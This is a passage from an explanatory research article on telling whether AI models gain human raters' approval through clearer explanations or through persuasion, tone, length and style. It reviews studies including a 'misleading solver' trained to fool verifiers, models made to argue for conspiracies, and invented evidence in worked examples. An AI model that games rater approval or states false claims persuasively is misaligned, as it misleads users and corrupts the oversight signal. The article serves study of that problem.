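Tone helps raters only if it differs between right and wrong answers. In the top row, raters who know nothing about the subject can judge answers fairly well by following the model's tone. In the middle row, following tone works no better than chance, even though the approval gap is zero in both rows.

People can quickly learn to use an AI's tone as a signal of whether it is right. Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds of a game about obscure capital cities, deciding each time whether to rely on an answer suggested by an AI agent named Marvin. When Marvin sounded confident whenever it was right and hedged whenever it was wrong, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. A separate group, which saw five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds, scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's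 tone was accurate again. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth.

Steyvers and colleagues found a similar benefit with real model answers. They kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In these ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not get more questions right themselves, because a reader can recognize a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. Someone who only has to approve or reject answers doesn't need to know a better one.

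*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that sounding unsure is not sufficient. In its experiment, 210 people read messages about where a player had placed a puzzle piece and rated how likely the placement was to be correct. The table gives results for three of the five conditions on scales of 0 to 100.

| Message | Apparent confidence | Perceived correctness | Rating of correct minus wrong placements |
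|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| "Self-hedged" | 56.6 | 61.5 | 8.8 |

The two kinds of hedged message sounded about equally unsure, but one helped readers tell correct placements from wrong ones three times as much as the other. Some of that benefit probably came from added detail, because messages that described the placement without hedging already produced a difference of 16.8. The self-hedged condition was also exploratory and had only 42 participants.

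Developers can train for calibration by rewarding stated confidence that turns out to be accurate. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) does this with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a model scores best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. One example is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right half the time would get an average penalty of 0.5 if it always said 100%, but only 0.25 if it always said 50%. This training requires a way to check the answers, and human ratings are often used in place of such a check.

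### A habit that can resemble persuasion

Dropping hedges from every answer is a surface habit that a model can learn in training. It does not yet amount to persuasion, because restoring the hedges should remove the extra approval.

The two can be hard to distinguish, because dropping hedges from all answers raises approval most for the kind of answer that was hedged most often. Suppose the old model hedged 25% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, while the new one hedges 10% of both. Suppose also that hedging lowers non-experts' approval by 20 percentage points, from 85% to 65% for correct answers and from 50% to 30% for wrong ones.

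TPR then rises from 80% to 83%, FPR rises from 40% to 48%, and discrimination (d′) falls from 1.09 to 1.00. These changes occur because raters have lost a useful warning; they judge plainly stated wrong answers exactly as they did before. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly suspect that the model had learned to defend its wrong answers. The evidence for persuasion would be stronger if approval had also risen among wrong answers with the same wording, or if hedges had become rarer on wrong answers than on correct ones.

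With 30% of answers correct, as in the running example, overall approval would rise from 52% to 58.5%. That would account for the whole six-point increase, but length already appeared to explain four of those points. Both estimates can be reasonable if the new model's longer answers also contain fewer hedges. Investigators should put length and stated confidence into the same equation to see how much each still contributes, rather than add the two estimates together.

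### Plotting approval against stated confidence

The test requires a measure of how confident each answer sounds. Researchers can ask a separate group of readers to rate the answers' confidence, as Hosking and colleagues did, without showing them the answer key or the approval ratings. A plain statement should usually count as confident, because Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain and emphatic statements about equally, nearly 90% of the time. Evasive answers need their own category, because if they are counted as low-confidence, high approval of them could hide the lower approval that answers usually get for admitting doubt.

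The investigator then plots approval against stated confidence, with separate lines for correct and wrong answers and for experts and non-experts. Combining correct and wrong answers would be misleading because, if confident answers are more often correct, the combined line will slope upward even for raters who judge only the content.

In this invented example, half the answers at each level of confidence are correct.

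| Approval rate | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, correct answers | 71% | 80% | 87% |
| Non-experts, wrong answers | 29% | 40% | 52% |
| Experts, correct answers | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Experts, wrong answers | 8% | 10% | 12% |

Each step up in confidence makes an answer seem better by about 0.3 to non-experts and 0.1 to experts on the scale used for d′, whether or not the answer is correct, so non-experts rely on tone more than experts do. D grows from 2 points among low-confidence answers to 17.5 among high-confidence ones. A model that switched most of its answers from low-confidence to high-confidence wording would therefore increase D without making any new arguments.

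If the experts' lines were as steep as the non-experts' on the d′ scale, that would mean expertise does not reduce the effect of tone. If only the non-experts' line for wrong answers sloped upward, a general liking for confidence would explain the result poorly, and the confident wrong answers might instead contain better arguments or subtler errors. Flat lines for both groups would suggest that tone has little effect on approval.

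The slopes can still mislead, because a model may use its most confident wording on the questions that are also easiest to judge. Assigning the tone at random avoids this problem. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows one way to do this. It swaps in words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely" whether or not the text contains an error, and checks that the changes don't affect length.

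## Clearer explanations that help non-experts judge

Length, smooth prose and confident wording can raise approval of answers that are no better than before, but clearer explanations can raise approval by helping non-experts judge. A non-expert who rejected a correct answer because they couldn't follow the reasoning may approve it once the model explains it better, which is an improvement. An investigator who sees only approval rates can't distinguish this improvement from persuasion.

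### The same approval from help and from persuasion

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct both before and after training. Before training, non-experts approve 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 48% of all answers. After training, they approve 63% of all answers. Either of the two changes in the table would produce this increase.

| | TPR | FPR | Approval rate | Rater accuracy | d′ |
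|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 48% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Explanations become clearer | 85% | 30% | 63% | 79% | 1.56 |
| Explanations become more persuasive | 60% | 67.5% | 63% | 49% | −0.20 |

Rater accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, counting both approvals of correct answers and rejections of wrong ones:

Rater accuracy = C·TPR + (1 − C)·(1 − FPR)

Non-experts recognize many correct answers that they used to reject when explanations become clearer, but they judge slightly worse than chance when explanations become more persuasive. In the second case, they approve wrong answers more often than correct ones, which makes d′ negative.

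Comparing non-experts with experts doesn't separate the two cases either. If experts approve 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones throughout, they approve 58% of all answers, so the expertise difference, D, rises from −10 to +5 points in both cases. In the first case, the whole rise comes from non-experts approving correct answers they had wrongly rejected before. A 15-point rise in D with no change in correctness would therefore look alarming even when non-experts are judging better.

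Clearer explanations can be distinguished from more persuasive ones by measuring approval of correct and incorrect answers separately. Clearer explanations raise only the true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers that non-experts approve, while more persuasive explanations raise only the false positive rate (FPR), the share of incorrect answers they approve.

### Answers that non-experts can use

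An answer can also be more useful to a non-expert because it is easier to act on. Suppose someone who has deleted a file asks how to recover it with Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of code. "Run git restore report.txt" is enough for a programmer, but a beginner may not know where to type the command, or that it works only from the right folder. A longer answer that explains this would get the same score when checked against an answer key, because both answers are correct.

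The first case in the table could describe this kind of improvement. Of every 100 answers, 60 are correct. If beginners approve the correct answers they can carry out, their approvals of correct answers could rise from 36 with the old explanations to 51 with the new ones. Fifteen more people recover their files, while the correctness score stays at 60%. Experts, who don't need the extra steps, approve 54 of the correct answers either way. The new explanations help beginners use correct answers without making them better at judging which answers are correct.

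Approval is then the better measure of how useful the model is to beginners, if they try each answer before rating it and can see whether the file came back. A parent who follows the earlier advice to boil nitrate out of tap water notices nothing wrong, so a clearer version of that advice would only lead more parents to follow it, and approval is the worse measure in cases like this, where users can't see the failure. Approval is also the wrong measure for anyone who needs to know how often the model is right, such as a hospital choosing between two models.

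Asking people how informative an answer was doesn't avoid this problem. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Participants rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory.

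### Training models to write solutions people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to produce the helpful case deliberately. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems in two roles. It earned reward for correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the misleading role, provided they convinced a much smaller model, the verifier. Each new round began by training the verifier on data that included solutions from earlier rounds, which made it harder to fool.

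They then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. Seventy-five contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper, made 15,983 judgments. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, so one who approved everything would have scored about 50%. Over successive training rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solver's work more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged it about as well as they had judged the model's solutions before this training, although the model now solved many more problems.

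By contrast, human accuracy on the misleading solver's solutions fell from round to round. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and could have grown more practiced or more tired. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The pilot also included a solver rewarded only for convincing the verifier, which is the closest of these arrangements to ordinary RLHF. Human accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly, so the pilot doesn't show whether training for approval alone helps people or misleads them.

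Rewarding only correct final answers made the solutions harder to check. The solver began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The contractors became slower and less accurate at checking them, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. Rewarding correctness is the natural remedy for learned persuasion, but it can make non-experts worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

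The helpful solver also solved fewer problems than the one trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid most of it. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The pair scored 56.9% on a set of math problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a model trained by a method like the older one. The experiments did not include human readers. The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, so people might approve more of them because they like the layout.

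### Explanations that help until they are wrong

The same style of explanation can help people when the AI's answer is right and mislead them when it is wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. The others also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included its verdict, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or the passages together with the explanation. The table shows how often participants judged correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

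| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Participants' overall accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They needed about 1.0 minute per claim with the explanations and 2.5 minutes with the passages. In an hour, someone reading explanations could judge about 44 claims correctly and 15 wrongly, compared with 17 correctly and 6 wrongly for someone reading passages. A score for the correctness of ChatGPT's verdicts measures neither this benefit nor the harm on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

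It is also unclear how much the explanations improved participants' judgment. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so a participant who adopted every verdict would have been more accurate than the average participant who read the explanations. No group saw the verdicts without the explanations, so the rise in accuracy from 59% to 74% could be mostly deference to a model that was usually right. Participants often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted ChatGPT. Rater accuracy is a better outcome to measure than approval, but investigators should compare it with the accuracy of approving every answer. In the opening example, approving every answer would be 60% accurate, and the non-experts with clearer explanations were 19 points more accurate than that.

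Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built this comparison into the experiments in *Confirmation bias*. Participants without specialized knowledge answered questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time, and they knew it was mostly but not always right. Reading arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model improved their accuracy where the model was wrong, but not overall. In the table above, arguments for both sides also helped when ChatGPT was wrong, but they lowered accuracy when it was right. In a second experiment, participants did their own online research and became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones.

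### How correctness and the cost of errors decide the balance

When an explanation raises both TPR and FPR, its effect on accuracy depends on how many answers are correct. In a third version of the opening example, TPR rises to 75% and FPR to 45%. Non-experts again approve 63% of the answers, and their accuracy rises from 64% to 67%. But d′ hardly changes, going from 0.78 to 0.80. They have only become more lenient, which raises their accuracy slightly because most of the answers are correct. If only 40% were correct, the same change would lower their accuracy from 66% to 63%.

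The kind of error matters too. Suppose an explanation raises TPR by *a* and FPR by *b*, and that approving a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The explanation does more good than harm if C·a is greater than k·(1 − C)·b, so the break-even level of correctness is:

C* = k·b / (a + k·b)

We can apply this to the results from Si and colleagues by counting participants as approving ChatGPT's verdict whenever they reached the same one, even if they never saw it. Participants who saw only the claim had a TPR of 61% and an FPR of 51%. Those who read the explanation had a TPR of 87% and an FPR of 65%.

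| Explanation compared with | Change in TPR | Change in FPR | C* if both errors cost the same | C* if approving a wrong answer costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | +26 points | +14 points | 35% | 73% |
| Wikipedia passages | +8 points | +19 points | 70% | 92% |

ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so its explanations were better than nothing even if approving a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one. They were better than the passages only if the two errors are about equally bad, not counting the time the explanations saved. These thresholds are rough because each group had 16 people and made only about 70 judgments on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. They also depend on people trusting a less accurate model just as much, but some readers would become more careful after catching a few mistakes.

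In training, approving a wrong answer is probably worse than rejecting a correct one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. The same explanations could therefore be good for users in a hurry but bad for raters whose judgments train the next model.

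### Adding an opposing argument

Persuasive skill can help or harm people depending on whether anyone argues back. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about short stories without letting them read the stories. AI models that had the text argued for one of two possible answers and could quote the story, and a program checked the quotations against it. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the correct answer half the time, and 88% when two models argued for opposite answers.

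Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made the judge more accurate when the models debated each other, but less accurate when a single model advised it. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so their arguments for wrong answers have more room to improve when selected for persuasiveness. Rating one answer at a time is more like hearing from a single adviser than judging a debate. However, the judge in this part of the study was an AI model, so the trend may not hold for people.

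More recent experiments have found smaller benefits for people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Recombining the published figures shows that the single adviser had two large effects that nearly cancelled: it raised accuracy from 62% to 84% when it was correct and lowered it from 61% to 37% when it was incorrect. If all errors count equally, the adviser would have to be right about 52% of the time to improve people's judgments overall, and it was right about half the time.

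Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the newest of these experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because the researchers had recruited many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. Anything that made those people less sure of their first answer would have raised their accuracy toward 50%, so only the gain above 50% can be fully credited to the debate.

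The larger benefit in the story experiment probably came partly from the quotations, which gave people evidence they could not otherwise see. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a model defending the wrong answer could invent a consistent story of its own. Someone rating a medical answer usually has no verified quotations to rely on.

Elasky and colleagues tested a case with no hidden evidence, using AI judges on programming and logic problems. When a model defended its own answer, the judge agreed with it more often, whether the answer was right or wrong. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections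 without checking them. Human raters who can't check an objection might do the same, but that needs testing on people.

### Measuring understanding instead of approval

Investigators can also test directly whether an explanation has helped non-experts understand, by asking them a new question that depends on the same reason and having them answer without the AI. Someone who understands that nitrate stays behind when water boils away should say the same about salt, while someone persuaded that nitrate leaves with the steam may expect salt to leave too. Asking the new question some days later would also show whether the reader remembered the reason.

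Carro and colleagues came close to this test in one group. Participants answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, the debate could be about whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the second question about whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than guessing. Participants also answered the second question right after the debate, so the result is weak evidence about lasting understanding. A limited search found no study that tested people later, without help, after they had rated AI explanations.

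A second test is to plant an error in a correct answer and see whether readers find it. The errors could come from the misleading solver from Kirchner and colleagues. In one of its late solutions, two people have to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each person $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. Every other step makes sense, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the division. Some late errors were more obvious, such as a solution that gave November 11 days.

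To compare two styles of explanation, researchers would plant the same error in both and show some readers copies without the error. They need these correct copies because a reader who objects to everything will also catch every planted error. A clearer style should help readers find the error without making them object to more of the correct copies. If a style makes the error harder to find, extra approval of its answers is not evidence that readers understand them better.

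Planted errors should not contradict the rest of the answer, unless the researchers want to measure how well people notice contradictions. Of the participants in the fact-checking experiment who correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 40.7% did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. If a model learns to argue more consistently, as Wen and colleagues reported after RLHF, its answers would lose this clue without becoming any more correct.

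In the third test, readers restate the reason in their own words without looking at the answer. A reader who writes "The water boils off and the nitrate stays in the pot" shows more understanding than one who writes "the explanation was detailed." Readers' ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute, since fluent or scientific-sounding text can raise them without improving comprehension.

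What people write can also differ from what they say they believe. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI could change belief in either direction, but it affected participants' practice social media posts mainly when it argued against the theory. People can also understand and accurately restate a false reason, such as "the nitrate leaves with the steam," so researchers should score both whether readers can repeat the reason and whether it is true.

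## Changing the answer or the rater's conditions

In the running example, length or missing hedges could explain most or all of the six unexplained points in the non-experts' approval gap. Counting words and hedges in existing answers can't show whether raters responded to these features or to better arguments. Investigators have to change one thing, either in the answers or in what raters can do with them, keep everything else the same, and see whether approval changes. Both kinds of experiment use saved answers from the old and new models, so neither requires retraining.

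### Making a matched rewrite

A matched rewrite changes one surface feature of an answer and keeps its claims and its correctness. Suppose the new model gave this wrong answer about nitrate in tap water:

> Good news: this is easy to deal with at home. Boiling the water for ten minutes removes the nitrate, because the nitrate leaves along with the steam. So just boil it for ten minutes.

To test the effect of length, we could cut the answer's first and last sentences, which add nothing of substance to the middle one. Cutting the words after "because" would also shorten the answer, but it would remove the only argument. If approval then fell, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the shorter length or the missing argument.

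The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one feature and write down in advance how approval should change if raters like it.
2. Rewrite a random sample of both correct and wrong answers.
3. Have experts compare the two versions without knowing which is the original. Keep only the pairs in which the claims and the correctness match, and report how many pairs failed.
4. Randomly assign versions to raters, so that each rater sees a mixture of originals and rewrites but only one version of any answer.
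5. Compare approval of the two versions separately for correct and wrong answers, and for experts and non-experts.

Step 2 includes wrong answers because a feature may affect them differently than correct ones. Fein and colleagues used matched rewrites to test how length affects reward models. An AI model expanded correct solutions to math problems from an average of 171 words to 477. Lengthening a correct solution made an older reward model more likely to choose it over a wrong one. It made several newer models less likely to do so, probably because their developers had tried to remove a preference for length and overcorrected. But Fein and colleagues lengthened only the correct solutions, so the test can't show whether lengthening a wrong solution makes it more likely to be approved, which is what matters for an approval gap.

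Step 3 can use a question from *AuthorMix* (2026), which asks whether a rewrite fully preserved the original's meaning, partially preserved it (with some content changed, lost or added) or substantially changed it. The experts should judge correctness separately, because changing a single number can make a wrong answer right while keeping nearly all of its content. In *RewriteLM* (2023), five language experts gave 80 rewrites separate scores for preserving content and for factuality. A linguist may not know what happens to nitrate when water boils, so an approval study would need experts in the subject.

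Small changes in meaning can affect how people rate a text. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) describes a human evaluation in which raters mostly tolerated reordered sentences and synonyms but heavily penalized subtle changes to the facts, changes in the implied intent and unsupported inferences. Those raters were judging the quality of rewrites. People who see only one version of an answer can't notice that its meaning has changed, but they may still be more or less likely to approve it because of what it now claims.

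In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a warm tone makes people agree with a chatbot. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of its suggestions, chosen at random, were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers after the chatbot had rewritten them to open with "Amazing question!", include emojis and end with an offer to continue the conversation. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, which confirmed that the rewriting had changed the tone.

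When the chatbots were wrong, participants agreed with the warm one more than with the neutral one. The two chatbots suggested the same answers and differed mainly in tone, so better arguments are an unlikely explanation. It is less clear whether warmth itself was responsible, because the added opening and closing lines probably made the answers longer, and participants could keep chatting with the chatbot, which stayed warm or neutral throughout.

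### When an AI model does the rewriting

Rewriting hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so investigators will usually want an AI model to do it. But models tend to change more than they are asked to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each. Even when told to make only necessary corrections, the models produced versions with 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the drafts. When the students revised their own essays, their use of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

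Some edits changed what the writer claimed. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." A model asked to correct only the grammar wrote that America is not ready until it can introduce them efficiently, which removes a hedge and adds a condition. Some of these changes may have been prompted by the experts' comments, which covered content as well as wording. But an investigator who used such a model to shorten answers could mistake the effect of a lost hedge for an effect of length.

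Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for these side effects by rewriting each answer twice. To measure the effect of length on a long answer, the AI model first shortens it and then lengthens the short version again. The comparison leaves out the original:

effect of length = approval of the re-lengthened version − approval of the shortened version

The AI model has rewritten both versions, so any polish it adds to everything it writes should cancel out. For answers that start out short, the model works in the reverse order, lengthening them and then shortening them again.

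In this invented example, the AI model also tidies clumsy sentences, which raises approval by three points.

| Version | Length | Tidied by the AI model | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Long | No | 60% |
| Rewrite | Short | Yes | 55% |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Long | Yes | 63% |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that length adds five points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct figure of eight.

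Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect on the score: whether a film review began with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos without being asked. The reward model gave one misspelled review a score of −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Across all the reviews, comparing the two rewrites correctly showed almost no effect, while the error from comparing the original with a single rewrite grew as the researchers added more typos.

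One of the method's two assumptions is that the side effects are the same in both directions. This is doubtful for length, because a model that has to make an answer longer may invent a fact to add. The experts in step 3 should check both rewrites for this reason. If the first rewrite drops a warning and the second doesn't restore it, the comparison is still fair, but it concerns an answer that the original model never gave.

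The other assumption is that side effects add the same amount to the score whatever the answer's other features. This fails for approval percentages near 0% and 100%, so investigators should analyze approval on the scale used for d′.

Reber and colleagues applied the method only to reward models and a program that classifies sentiment, so it still needs testing on human raters. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60, so most of a study's budget can go to experts and raters.

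### Exchanging the two models' styles

Matched rewrites test only the features the investigator thinks of, and raters may respond to others. Fein and colleagues found that reward models gave text slightly higher or lower scores depending on how likely particular language models were to write it. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They may partly reflect content, but they suggest that a model can have a recognizable style that can't be detected by counting words and bold phrases.

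A style exchange presents the content of one model's answer entirely in another model's style. The investigator picks questions that both the old and the new model answered wrongly. Experts list the claims, arguments and evidence in each answer. Using these lists and samples of each model's style, a human or AI writer produces four versions, one for each pairing of content and style. The writer should rewrite even the two versions that pair a model's content with its own style, so that any side effects of rewriting are the same in all four.

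Suppose non-experts approve 40% of the old model's wrong answers and 62% of the new model's. The table shows one question in all four versions, with invented approval rates for the whole set of wrong answers. The county trial never took place.

| Claims | Style | Example | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Boil it ten minutes. Nitrate leaves with the steam. | 40% |
| Old | New | **Yes, boiling works.** If you boil the water for ten minutes, the nitrate will leave along with the steam. | 48% |
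| New | Old | Boil it ten minutes. County trial: nitrate fell 90%. | 44% |
| New | New | **Yes, boiling works.** If you boil the water for ten minutes, the nitrate will fall by 90%, as a county trial found. | 62% |

The new style adds 8 points to the old claims and 18 to the new ones, an average of 13. The new claims add 4 points in the old style and 14 in the new style, an average of 9. The two averages add up to the full rise of 22 points.

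The averages don't show that 10 points appear only when the new style and the new claims are combined. The style alone adds 8 points and the claims alone add 4. A polished paragraph may make the invented trial look more authoritative than clipped notes do. If so, removing either the polish or the false evidence would prevent more errors than that feature causes on its own.

On average, nine points come from the new model's choice of claims, arguments and evidence, but this doesn't prove that it learned to persuade. Its wrong answers may contain fewer obvious mistakes, as a more capable model's might. To check this, experts who haven't seen the approval rates can grade how subtle each error is, and the investigator can then compare approval rates for answers whose errors are equally subtle.

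Even if the new arguments are more convincing at the same level of subtlety, training on approval may not be the reason. A model trained on more research papers may cite more studies, including some that don't exist, without being rewarded for it. Ruling this out requires comparing models that differ only in whether their developers trained them on approval.

A simpler version of the experiment puts both models' answers into one common style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) did this with AI judges, which tend to favor their own answers. When another model rewrote both answers in each pair to be attractive and humorous, the judges favored their own less, but some bias remained, which the paper suggests may be due to content. With human raters, the same method would show whether the new model's wrong answers still got more approval in a shared style. It would not reveal the 10 points that depend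 on the combination.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Their answers were similar to ChatGPT's in length, authoritative tone and use of lists, but less factual. They still did well in human evaluations. This resembles putting the old claims in the new style, but the study didn't hold the claims constant, so it can't show how many points the style added.

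### Changing what raters can do

Investigators can also keep the answers the same and change the conditions in which raters judge them. They might give raters more time, access to sources, a checking tool, a warning or a lesson in the subject. They should assign raters to these conditions at random and have each group judge answers from both the old and the new model. They can then measure how much each condition changes the new model's lead, which is 22 points for the wrong answers above.

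Giving raters more time should reduce the lead if they judge by length or tone because they are in a hurry. It should help less with the false citation to the county trial, because rereading a citation doesn't reveal that it is false. If the new model's explanations are easier to follow, extra time should mainly help raters recognize correct answers from the old model they would otherwise have rejected. These predictions are untested, as a limited search found no recent experiment that varied only the time available for judging AI answers.

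**Sources and tools.** *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ten conditions, each with a different group of raters, who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning or verdict. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

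Raters who saw only search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker's verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was correct (84–86%) but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A tool for investigating approval gaps should therefore provide evidence without the verdict, because an experiment that shows the verdict may measure trust in a second AI system.

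People don't always use the tools they are given. Yazan and colleagues gave participants a web search button and recorded the pages they visited. Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, and this depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the answers. If a tool leaves an approval gap unchanged, the investigator needs to know whether raters opened it.

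**A general warning** that answers may be wrong should make raters approve fewer answers, including correct ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The table shows how often people switched to the advice when their first answer differed from it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

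| Addition to the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify the information | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and implied answers made people less willing to follow both correct and incorrect advice, although the declines for correct advice could be due to chance. The reminder seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, which is more than a warning would normally be expected to do. But none of the additions did this on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. The logic task also used only two questions, so the result may not apply to other questions.

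**Training in the subject.** A short lesson on why nitrate stays behind when water boils should help raters reject either model's wrong answers on that topic. It should also reduce the new model's lead, whether that came from style or false arguments, because raters would no longer depend on either. A comparison group needs a lesson of the same length on another subject, since any lesson might make people more careful.

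Practice at checking facts may help as well. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, but the researchers didn't assign practice at random, and the less able raters may have dropped out. By the later round, showing quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made raters less accurate. Investigators should therefore run all the conditions at the same time, with equally experienced raters.

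### Why closing the gap doesn't identify the cause

Suppose that raters with a good search tool approve 15% of wrong answers from both the old and the new model, so the 22-point lead disappears. This would show that checking works, but it would be little evidence that the new model had been exploiting people's inability to check. A rater who looks up nitrate will reject the answer whether the bold text, the confident tone or the county trial would otherwise have convinced them.

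Looking at where the tool helps most doesn't distinguish strategic persuasion from a liking for style either. Under strategic persuasion, the lead should be largest on questions that raters can't check unaided, so the tool should reduce it most there. A liking for style predicts the same pattern, because raters rely most on length and tone when they can't check the content.

A narrower tool is more informative. Suppose raters get a program that shows only whether each cited study exists, and their approval of the old model's wrong answers stays at 40% while their approval of the new model's falls from 62% to 53%. Invented studies would then seem to account for about nine points of the original 22-point gap, although learning that one study doesn't exist may make raters doubt the rest of the answer. A button that shows every answer as plain text would target formatting and leave the arguments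 intact. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes aids that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves from aids that help them understand how reliable the system is. Researchers can use either kind to identify a cause only if it affects one possible cause much more than the others.

### How many judgments are needed

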